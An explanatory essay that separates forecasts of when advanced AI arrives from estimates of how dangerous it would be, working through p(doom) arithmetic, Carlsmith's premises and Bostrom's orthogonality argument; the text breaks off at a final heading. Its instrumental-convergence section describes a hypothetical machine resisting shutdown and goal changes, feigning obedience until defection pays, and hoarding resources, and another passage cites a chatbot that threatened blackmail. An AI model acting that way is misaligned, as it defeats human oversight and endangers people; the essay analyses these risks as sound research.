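# AI timelines and the existence of AI existential risk: two questions in one debate

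## The separate questions in the debate about AI existential risk

AI existential risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and drastically worse off. Philosophers and computer scientists were writing about it well before 2022, when the release of ChatGPT brought the subject into politics and the newspapers. The debate is hard to follow, largely because participants are often answering different questions. One person dismisses the risk because she thinks nobody will build a machine capable of such harm for generations, if ever. Another expects such machines within a few years but sees no reason they would harm anyone. Both will say they are not worried about AI, but their reasons are separate, so an argument that refutes one does not refute the other.

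### The terms

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's power or prospects, though writers draw the boundary in different places. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose reserving the term for extinction, but note that philosophers also count a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) include a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their own future. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political control but let people run their private lives. Many writers don't define their terms, and Swoboda and colleagues found that both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and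 "existential" more or less interchangeably.

The choice of definition can more than double an estimate. *My AI Opinions* (2026), by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, defines a point of no return, past which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to. He also gives 20% as his p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability of AI-caused catastrophe. If those AIs do not eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a tyranny that uses AI. Thirty per cent of the remaining 80% is 24%, so his figure is about 44% if the definition includes these other outcomes.

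*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work. Almost every forecaster interprets that phrase differently, so a forecast of "AGI by 2030" means little unless the forecaster says which definition it uses. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people. Alexander uses an economic definition, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) includes his wording in a table of rival definitions, alongside the objection that human cognition is not general.

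*Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. One source of confusion is that forecasts tend to be about AGI, while arguments about catastrophe tend to be about superintelligence. But catastrophe may not require superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of roughly human-level AIs controlling weapons systems and large parts of the economy could also end up in a destructive conflict with people.

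Three more terms concern time. *Timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. *Takeoff speed* is how fast AI's capability, or its effect on the world, grows after AGI arrives. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its invention into use across the economy. Alexander's forecasts show how much these can differ. He gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034. His median is four years from AGI until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and ten years from AGI until AI does half of all knowledge-work jobs. So he expects AI to surpass the best scientists before offices have finished adopting earlier, less capable AI. His median for superintelligence, which he defines as AI that can advance technology a century in one year, is also ten years after AGI, but he gives a 25% chance that it takes less than two years and a 25% chance that it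 takes more than fifty.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and *misalignment* is the failure to do so. Some definitions, such as the one in the glossary of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, refer instead to human values and interests, which may well conflict with what a developer intends. Misalignment also varies in severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an early version of a well-known chatbot that produced a message threatening to blackmail and expose a user. The system counts as misaligned because nobody intended that output, but the message was far from a catastrophe. The report leaves open whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the leading companies have yet to find a clear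 method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

### The standard risk case

The best-known argument that AI threatens humanity has five steps. Each step is an answer to a separate question, and a reader can accept some of the answers and reject others.

1. People are able to build AI far more capable than themselves. (Can such AI be built at all?)
2. They will build it, and within a span of time that matters to people deciding what to do now. (When?)
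3. Making such AI pursue what its developers intend is so hard that some of it will have goals that conflict with people's. (How hard is alignment?)
4. AI with conflicting goals would have a reason to take power from humans and the means to do it. (Would it have both the reason and the power to disempower humanity?)
5. Governments, companies and the public would fail to prevent this, or to reverse it, before it became permanent. (Would society respond in time?)

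If all five steps hold, the outcome is an existential catastrophe. Two claims from philosophy support the steps about goals and power. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

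Published versions divide the argument differently. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) uses six premises about what will happen by 2070: (1) it will be possible and financially feasible to build the relevant systems; (2) people will have strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) this will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity; and (6) that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes, Carlsmith conditions each premise on the ones before it. His question about alignment is therefore how hard it will be to build superhuman AI aligned, supposing that people can and want to build it, rather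 than whether there will be misaligned superhuman AI. Someone can answer that question even if they doubt that people will be able to build such AI or want to.

Cappelen and colleagues need only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then identify four ways humanity might survive. The science might prove too difficult. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful AI might have goals that keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals. These scenarios match the questions above fairly well, except that in none of them does humanity survive because AI arrives late. The analysis covers a few thousand years, so a delay of several decades makes little difference to it. For instance, they treat a shortage of training data as an objection that may matter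 more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia.

The list also has no separate step for takeoff speed, which mainly affects whether society could respond in time. Carlsmith does not consider a sudden takeoff essential to the argument, though some participants think the whole dispute depends on it.

Rejecting the five steps of the standard case does not show that AI is safe, because they describe only one route to disaster. People might use AI to make biological weapons, with no misaligned system involved. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a slower route, in which smaller AI-induced harms weaken economic and political structures until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

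### The date and the danger

In 2017, while discussing a survey of AI researchers, Alexander distinguished the question of when AI will arrive from the question of whether it will be dangerous. A person can consistently believe that AI will arrive very soon and be perfectly safe, or that it is a long way off but people urgently need to start preparing. He complained that popular accounts merge the two questions, so that anyone who voices a worry about AI gets the reply that nothing of the kind will happen soon.

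The *conditional risk* is the probability of an existential catastrophe given that somebody builds superintelligence. A timeline gives the probability that somebody will have built it by each year. Any answer to one question is logically consistent with any answer to the other. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the two in its restatement of Carlsmith's argument, which lists "timelines" as a precondition and misalignment and power-seeking as claims of their own. Alexander also largely separates them in his p(doom) of 20%. He thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return, but this barely lowers his estimate, partly because he expects a pause mostly to postpone the danger.

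When advanced AI arrives and how dangerous it is may still be connected in practice. For example, a later arrival leaves more time for alignment research. But any such connection is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

People hold all four combinations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AGI soon and fears it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he gave 2029 as his median forecast. He called even the scenario's happier ending, in which developers pause at the last minute to solve alignment, a "terrifying path".

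Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is at least as pessimistic about the outcome but expects AGI much later. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the following 10 to 15 years and put his median at about 2075, though he warned that the numbers were rough. He also wrote, "If AGI comes, everyone dies." In a later comment, he said he still basically thought all of this.

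Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google is a reasonable example of someone who thinks AGI is near and not an existential threat, though his standard for AGI is low. In 2023, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that AGI had arrived. The essay counts the frontier models of 2023 as AGI and treats superintelligence as "a whole other project". Earlier that year, Agüera y Arcas had co-written another essay, *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, without Norvig. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades working on AGI, has a more ambitious idea of it and is also optimistic, especially if many people develop it in the open. In *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, Shapira introduces him as a firm opponent of the pessimists.

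The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts both that advanced AI will arrive soon and that it poses an existential risk. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", and said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), her paper on AI forecasting, describes four fallacies that lead AI researchers to make overconfident predictions. The paper gives no year for the arrival of advanced AI, so the view that she expects it late is an inference from her general position.

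| | AGI soon, or already here | AGI late |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential danger** | Daniel Kokotajlo, median 2029, interviewed by Rodriguez | Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, median about 2075, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* |
| **No serious existential danger** | Blaise Agüera y Arcas, in his essay with Norvig for the date and *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* for the danger | Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, for the date and as quoted by Swoboda and colleagues for the danger |

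The table simplifies people's opinions. Most people in the debate hold probabilities, and Alexander, with a median of 2034 and a p(doom) of 20%, fits neither row well. The table also has no cell for people who think that nobody can ever build such AI, because the question of what it would do doesn't arise for them. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, for example, take this view in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*.

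### How the two get confused

Much of the confusion comes from the word "risk", which can mean either a possibility or an imminent threat. A geologist who speaks of the earthquake risk in San Francisco means that a large earthquake can happen there, while a resident who hears that the city is at risk tonight prepares to leave. Writers on AI switch between these senses, sometimes within a sentence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes existential risk as "not the pressing problem alarmists think it is", but also says that AI laboratories must eventually face it if they want to build generally intelligent systems. A sceptic could quote the first claim and an activist the second, but the two are compatible because the first is about urgency and the second is about danger.

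News reports also tend to join the two. When Google DeepMind published a safety paper in April 2025, the headline of Nolan (2025), *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, also mentioned threats that could "permanently destroy humanity". A reader who thought the 2030 date absurd could easily dismiss the warning too. Benson-Tilsen sees a similar mistake among people who take the danger seriously. He worries that their belief that AGI will come soon has fused with their motivation to work together against the risk, so that doubting the forecast feels like abandoning the cause.

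Experts can also confuse the two questions. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent to the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* answered, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" If true, this claim about the current method probably means general AI will arrive later, but it doesn't show whether AI produced by some other method would be dangerous. Another respondent named the opposite misconception, the assumption that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

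## How an arrival date enters an estimate of risk

People usually state the risk from AI as a single percentage, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2050. Any figure with a deadline includes a forecast of when AI will arrive, even if the person giving it has never thought about the date separately. Simple arithmetic can separate that forecast from the rest of the estimate.

### The formula

*Risk by a date* is the chance that an AI-caused existential catastrophe happens before a stated year. To calculate it, take each year up to the deadline, multiply the chance that superintelligence arrives in that year by the chance that an arrival then leads to catastrophe before the deadline, and add up the results:

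R(T) = Σ a(t) × c(t, T), for all years t up to T

Here T is the deadline, a(t) is the chance that superintelligence first arrives in year t, and c(t, T) is the chance of catastrophe by T if it does. We can add the yearly figures because the first arrival can happen in only one year.

The deadline also appears in the second factor because a catastrophe may take time to unfold. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives in 2030, a 30% chance that it arrives in 2038, and a 40% chance that it arrives after 2040. She thinks any arrival has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, which would take five years to unfold. Only the 2030 arrival adds to her estimate of the risk by 2040, because a catastrophe following the 2038 arrival would come in 2043. Her estimate is therefore 10% of 30%, or 3%, even though she gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2040.

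If catastrophe would quickly follow arrival and the conditional risk is the same whatever the year of arrival, the formula reduces to the chance of arrival by the deadline times the conditional risk. The conditional risk may depend on the year, though, since a later arrival leaves more time for safety research.

### Two people who both say 4%

Suppose Asha and Ben both estimate the risk by 2040 at 4%. Asha thinks superintelligence will probably come soon and probably be fine. Ben thinks it probably won't come soon but would be much more dangerous if it did. The table also includes their views about the rest of the century. It is based on the assumption that any catastrophe would happen within months of superintelligence arriving.

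| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by 2040 | 80% | 20% |
| Conditional risk | 5% | 20% |
| **Risk by 2040** | **4%** | **4%** |
| Chance of arrival by 2100 | 96% | 90% |
| **Risk by 2100** | **4.8%** | **18%** |

Moving the deadline to 2100 barely changes Asha's answer, because she already expected superintelligence by 2040. Ben's answer more than quadruples, even though nothing about AI has changed and neither of them has changed their mind.

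News would also separate their estimates. If a company built superintelligence tomorrow, Asha's estimate would rise to 5% and Ben's to 20%. If nobody had built it by 2040, Asha would still put the risk over the rest of the century at 4%, because she would see an 80% chance of superintelligence arriving in those years. Ben would put the risk at 17.5%. A late arrival would be evidence against Asha's timeline, but not evidence about which of them was right about the danger.

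### Carlsmith's six premises

Real estimates are messier, but Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is explicit enough that its steps can be examined separately. Its first premise is about the timing of systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. These are Carlsmith's conditional probabilities from the original 2021 version.

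| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some misaligned ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
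| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of Carlsmith's doubts are about what happens after the technology becomes feasible. On the second premise, he allows a 20% chance that people will get the work done with collections of specialised systems that don't plan in the relevant sense. On the fourth, he expects smaller accidents to give people some warning. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

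If Carlsmith had been certain, rather than 65% confident, that the technology would be feasible by 2070, his estimate would have risen from 5.1% to about 8% (5.1% divided by 65%). Certainty about the other five premises would have raised it to 65%. Someone who thinks his estimate is far too low must therefore disagree with him about more than the date.

The 8% is a conditional risk, but it still depends on timing because the remaining premises also have to come true by 2070. If the systems became feasible in 2069, there would be hardly any time for the rest. Carlsmith noted that his figures would be higher with a later deadline, or if he assumed that people develop sufficiently advanced systems.

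A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too high. The two statements are equivalent, but 35 of those 95 percentage points come from the possibility that nobody will be able to build the systems by then. For anyone who cares about the years after 2070, that possibility would only postpone the risk.

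In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the premises. The first premise can't explain the whole increase, since even certainty about it would only have brought the total to 8%. He must also have raised his probability for at least one other premise, perhaps partly because an earlier arrival leaves more time before 2070 for things to go wrong. By 2025, he had dropped the deadline. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, which announced his move from a grant-making foundation to an AI company, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That might be a higher estimate than the one from 2022, or the same estimate without a date.

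Carlsmith discusses the worry, sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy, that people who multiply a chain of probabilities hesitate to give any single premise a very high one, so every extra premise lowers the answer. They may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the later ones. As a partial check, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of his original six premises.

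A later exercise suggests the worry is reasonable. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reports that superforecasters, generalists with a good record in forecasting tournaments, put the timing premise at 80%, higher than his own estimate, and the overall risk at 1%, much lower than his. Multiplying their median probabilities for the six premises gives a risk of about 0.2%.

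Carlsmith also tried low and high values for each premise and got overall estimates between about 1% and 40%. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that an average can mislead when the range is that wide. Suppose a risk is the product of two factors, and each factor is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The product could be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The average is 25%, but in three cases out of four the risk is 9% or less. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be under 3%. The average is still usually the relevant number for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the reason to spend anything is the one case in four where the risk is high.

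### Alexander's dates and his 20%

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity, but does not tie that estimate to a date.

Estimating the risk by a given date from these opinions requires one more figure, the time from AGI to the point of no return. Alexander gives a 25% chance that this gap is less than three years, a 50% chance that it is less than ten, and a 75% chance that it is less than fifty. The calculation here assumes that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. There is a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2034 and the gap is under ten years, so the chance of reaching the point of no return by 2044 is at least 25%. It is at most about 50%. The chance of reaching that point by 2044 is at most 75% if AGI arrives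 by 2034, and at most 50% if AGI arrives in the following decade. The chances of those two arrival periods are a half and a quarter, and half of 75% plus a quarter of 50% is 50%. Multiplying the lower and upper bounds by 20% gives a risk of between 5% and 10% by 2044.

Alexander doesn't make this calculation himself, and it is rough. It treats early and late arrivals as equally dangerous, and it dates the catastrophe from the moment people can no longer prevent it. His dates also assume no nuclear war and no international pause in AI research, although he thinks a pause is fairly likely.

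A pause can affect dated and undated estimates of risk very differently. Alexander thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years. If one began soon, it would remove nearly all of the risk between now and 2044, but the prospect of a pause barely lowers his undated estimate of 20%.

His 20% does depend on how hard people work on safety. If companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged them to, he would put the figure at 50%. So even a conditional risk is hard to interpret without knowing how much safety effort the forecaster assumes.

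### Why undated figures can't be compared

Most people who quote a p(doom) give much less information than this. Suppose two people each say 10%, and both think there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2040. One means a 10% risk by 2040, so her conditional risk is 20%. The other means a 10% risk if anyone ever builds superintelligence, so his risk by 2040 is 5%. Her estimate is twice his on either measure, but a survey that asked only for p(doom) would record 10% for both.

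People who agree can also give different numbers. Someone who says "7% by 2044" and someone who says "20%" might both hold exactly Alexander's opinions. Nobody can tell without asking them what they count as doom, what date their estimate runs to, and how likely they think the AI in question is to exist by then.

Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that this bewildered experts, and add that they themselves would want a number about a thousand times smaller before calling anyone a techno-optimist. How alarming a 15% chance of extinction is also depends on the period it covers, since almost anyone would consider it an emergency if the period were a decade, but it would be less urgent if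 the period were a thousand years.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is a much more fundamental problem than missing dates. They argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, and that a probability nobody can explain doesn't provide one. They don't object to academics or companies forecasting existential risk.

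Forecasters usually justify a risk estimate by counting past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident because they have records of many similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of cases for extinction caused by AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths so far to establish a trend, and that projecting one would describe current AI rather than the future systems that people worry about.

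Another way is to use a reliable model, as scientists can for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Researchers have tried something similar for AGI by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far shakier than the physics. Even if the assumptions were right, they would only help predict when AGI will arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

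That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. A second also knows it but never reports less than 1%, so she badly overstates the risk of very rare events. To be 95% sure of seeing the first outscore the second, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for an entire career without being detected. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most of the errors overstate the risk, because people worried about AI are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts.

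The thought experiment is less damaging to the estimates in this section than it may appear, because it concerns the difference between 1% and one in a million. By the paper's formula, if the second forecaster refused to go below 10%, the judge would need something like ten thousand forecasts under the first rule. Almost no one makes that many, but the problem shrinks quickly as the probabilities grow. The paper's point about the lack of comparable cases is harder to answer, and it applies to an estimate of 20% as much as to one of 1%.

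Their objection applies much more strongly to conditional risk than to timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because a forecaster who has correctly predicted earlier milestones has shown relevant skill. Their main complaint about these forecasts is that the milestones are defined too weakly. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, which defined a match by performance on graduate exams. More than 1,300 forecasters had collectively put the chance at 96%. They agreed with the forecast but thought it meant very little for policy.

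Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends the use of probabilities in policy. Hickman was a product manager at Metaculus and disclosed this in the essay. According to a summary posted under the essay, two of the reasons are that explicit forecasts let people track who has been right about AI progress and that they complement other tools such as scenario planning. The first reason is a good one for timelines but weaker for conditional risk, since nobody can check a forecast of extinction afterwards.

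The best reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still rely on one. As Carlsmith observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, people who try to influence the future are often making bets about it even if they never write down a forecast. Suppose a government rejects a safety measure that everyone agrees would be worth adopting if it cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the government is weighing benefits against drawbacks, it is acting as though the measure would cut the risk by less than that. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related point, asking how, if the risk is so uncertain, they can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably make things worse.

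Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and that help even if the risk is negligible. The same reader accepted this but asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. A rule about the burden of proof doesn't settle that question, because people can reasonably disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts against a danger it might have only one chance to prevent.

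I think the objection shows that 5% or 20% shouldn't be treated as a measurement for officials to use in a cost-benefit analysis. It is a much weaker reason to stop using numbers in argument, which is what Carlsmith mainly wanted them for. He says his figures are unstable and change with his mood, but he prefers them to phrases like "significant risk" because they make it easier for people to disagree productively. Without numbers, Asha and Ben would both have said that the risk by 2040 was small but worth taking seriously, and might never have discovered that they disagree about almost everything else.

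## The view that the danger does not depend on the date

Some of the people most worried about AI say they have no idea when superintelligence will arrive. They claim only that it will be extremely dangerous whenever it does, so they don't think expecting a late arrival is a reason to lower one's estimate of the conditional risk. Their case rests on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, neither of which involves a date.

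### Why a more intelligent machine might not have better goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that nobody should count on a very intelligent machine being wise. By intelligence, he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end, which is useful whatever the end is. Someone who is good at planning routes can drive an ambulance or a getaway car, and getting better at it won't make her prefer the ambulance. If the same is true of intelligence in general, people can infer very little about what a machine will try to do from how intelligent it is. This reasoning supports the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

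Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent machine might not work out what is morally right, or might not do it. If David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, the machine could learn every moral truth and remain indifferent. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if moral beliefs can motivate on their own, the machine might have some other desire strong enough to override them, or it might be an excellent planner that never forms those beliefs. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. The man may well be irrational, but he can plan as competently as anyone else, and a machine's power would come from competent planning.

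Bostrom thinks people resist this conclusion because they judge all minds by human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Evolution made people care about food, injury, their children and their reputations, but a machine need not care about any of these.

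He allows some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower version of the thesis in three steps: superintelligent agents with almost any goal are physically possible; if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with a very wide range of goals; and the same is true of any superintelligence that people could build, directly or indirectly.

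All of this is about which machines are possible, and it doesn't show that anyone will build one whose goals conflict with people's. Bostrom comes closer to that conclusion when he says it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, than one with human-like values. People now dispute this engineering claim with evidence from present systems. Philosophers have also attacked both theses directly. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) examines four lines of attack, including the view that there are objective moral facts.

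### Why a harmless goal might lead to harmful behaviour

A machine with an odd goal could be harmless, but instrumental convergence is meant to show why a very capable one might not be. Bostrom, building on work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, argues that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal.

One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Suppose it is very capable and wants as many digits as possible. It then has at least four reasons to behave in ways its engineers would not like:

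1. It can calculate more digits if it stays in operation, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown.
2. If the engineers gave it a different goal, it would stop working on pi, so it has a reason to prevent them from changing its goal.
3. Better reasoning and faster hardware would produce more digits per second, so it has a reason to improve both.
4. More computers and more energy would also produce more digits, so it has a reason to gather resources, and there is no point at which it has enough.

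The machine's reason to avoid shutdown can be strong. Suppose it calculates a trillion digits a day, and the engineers plan to switch it off tomorrow. If it cooperates, it calculates one trillion more. If it resists, there is a 99% chance that they switch it off immediately and a 1% chance that it runs for another ten years, or 3,650 days. Resisting therefore yields 36.5 trillion digits on average, compared with one trillion for cooperating, which gives the machine a reason to resist even if it doesn't fear death or dislike the engineers.

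The same goal can also produce good behaviour. Suppose the engineers instead plan to run the machine for ten years, and successful resistance would let it run for a hundred. Cooperating is the better choice if resistance has less than a 10% chance of success. An engineer watching the machine would see a perfectly obedient system. Bostrom warns that such a machine's behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating. Destroying humanity could serve its goal because people could threaten its plans and are made of matter it could use.

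In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an essay in IEEE Spectrum, the computer scientist Stuart Russell rejects the common suggestion of simply switching such a machine off, because a superintelligent machine would have thought of that too. A modest goal does not necessarily solve the problem either. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still gain a little certainty by checking the count repeatedly. If using resources has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do, it has a reason to keep acquiring them for more checks.

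There are exceptions here as well. A machine might accept a change to its own goals to make a promise others can trust. If it had no easy way to gather resources, or had equally powerful rivals, expansion might not be worthwhile. The example also assumes a machine that pursues a single goal as effectively as it can, and real AI systems may not resemble that. But the reasoning does not depend on whether engineers build the machine in 2030 or 2130.

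### How people who hold the view set timing aside

When Bostrom developed the argument into a book, *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote in the preface that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near, or that anyone could predict its date with any precision. He thought superintelligence somewhat likely to arrive this century but wasn't sure. Betz (2017) formally reconstructed the argument in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. The main thesis of the reconstruction, which includes no year, is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of a superintelligence explosion, and that such an explosion is a serious possibility.

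*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help them build their nests. One of them asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls, but the flock flies off to look for an egg, leaving two or three birds behind to work on the problem. The order of events matters in the argument about AI too. The date matters only because it affects whether people learn to control superintelligence before they build it. If they do, they may be fine even if it comes soon, but if they don't, a late arrival won't save them.

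Russell makes the point with a comparison to aliens. In 2014, he and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, asked readers of The Independent to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in a few decades. The four thought that people would hardly tell the aliens to call when they got here, but that the world was treating AI more or less this way. Russell used the comparison again in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In that version, as TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts, the aliens email that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic out-of-office reply.

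The comparison is a good reply to people who think a wait of several decades is a reason to do nothing, a position Russell also opposed in an exchange with the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. But it does not show that AI is dangerous, because readers already assume that superior aliens would be a threat. A sceptic doubts that anything comparable is coming or that it would do harm. The length of the wait also matters to some extent, since few people would start preparing now if the aliens had said they would arrive in 30,000 years.

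In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris retold the story with a wait of 50 years. His own argument starts from three assumptions: intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their machines, and human intelligence is nowhere near the maximum. If all three are true, superintelligence will arrive eventually, however slow the progress. AI researchers often reassured people that it was 50 or 100 years away. Harris called any appeal to the time horizon "a total non sequitur", because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely, and 50 years may not be enough.

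So the date does matter on Harris's account, but only in combination with an estimate of how long preparation will take. His three assumptions imply only that superintelligence will arrive. To show that it would be dangerous, he needs the further claim that even a slight difference between people's goals and those of a far more competent machine could destroy humanity. He compares this to people wiping out an ant colony when they build a house, even though they don't hate ants.

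The most confident version of this view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They consider it an "easy call" that superintelligence would kill everyone, but a "hard call" when it will arrive. The distinction is sound in general. Someone watching a boat fill with water can be sure it will sink if nobody bails it out, without knowing when.

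Yudkowsky and Soares use the physicist Leo Szilard as an example in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on their book's website. Szilard was the first person to correctly predict nuclear chain reactions, but when he wrote a letter in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, he had no way to know that the first one would be ready for testing in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an unknown date could still be near. On Metaculus, the community forecast for the first truly general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. They conclude that people must be able to act while the date is uncertain, because a clearer warning may never come.

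Some people online put the view more briefly, saying that the only timeline that matters is whether superintelligence arrives within one's lifetime. This may appeal to people who distrust predictions of AGI within a few years, but even many who share the fear think it goes too far. If superintelligence is several decades away, people could try to enhance human intelligence first and have the enhanced researchers work on alignment, but that plan is useless if superintelligence is five years away.

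### Whether anything could prove the view wrong

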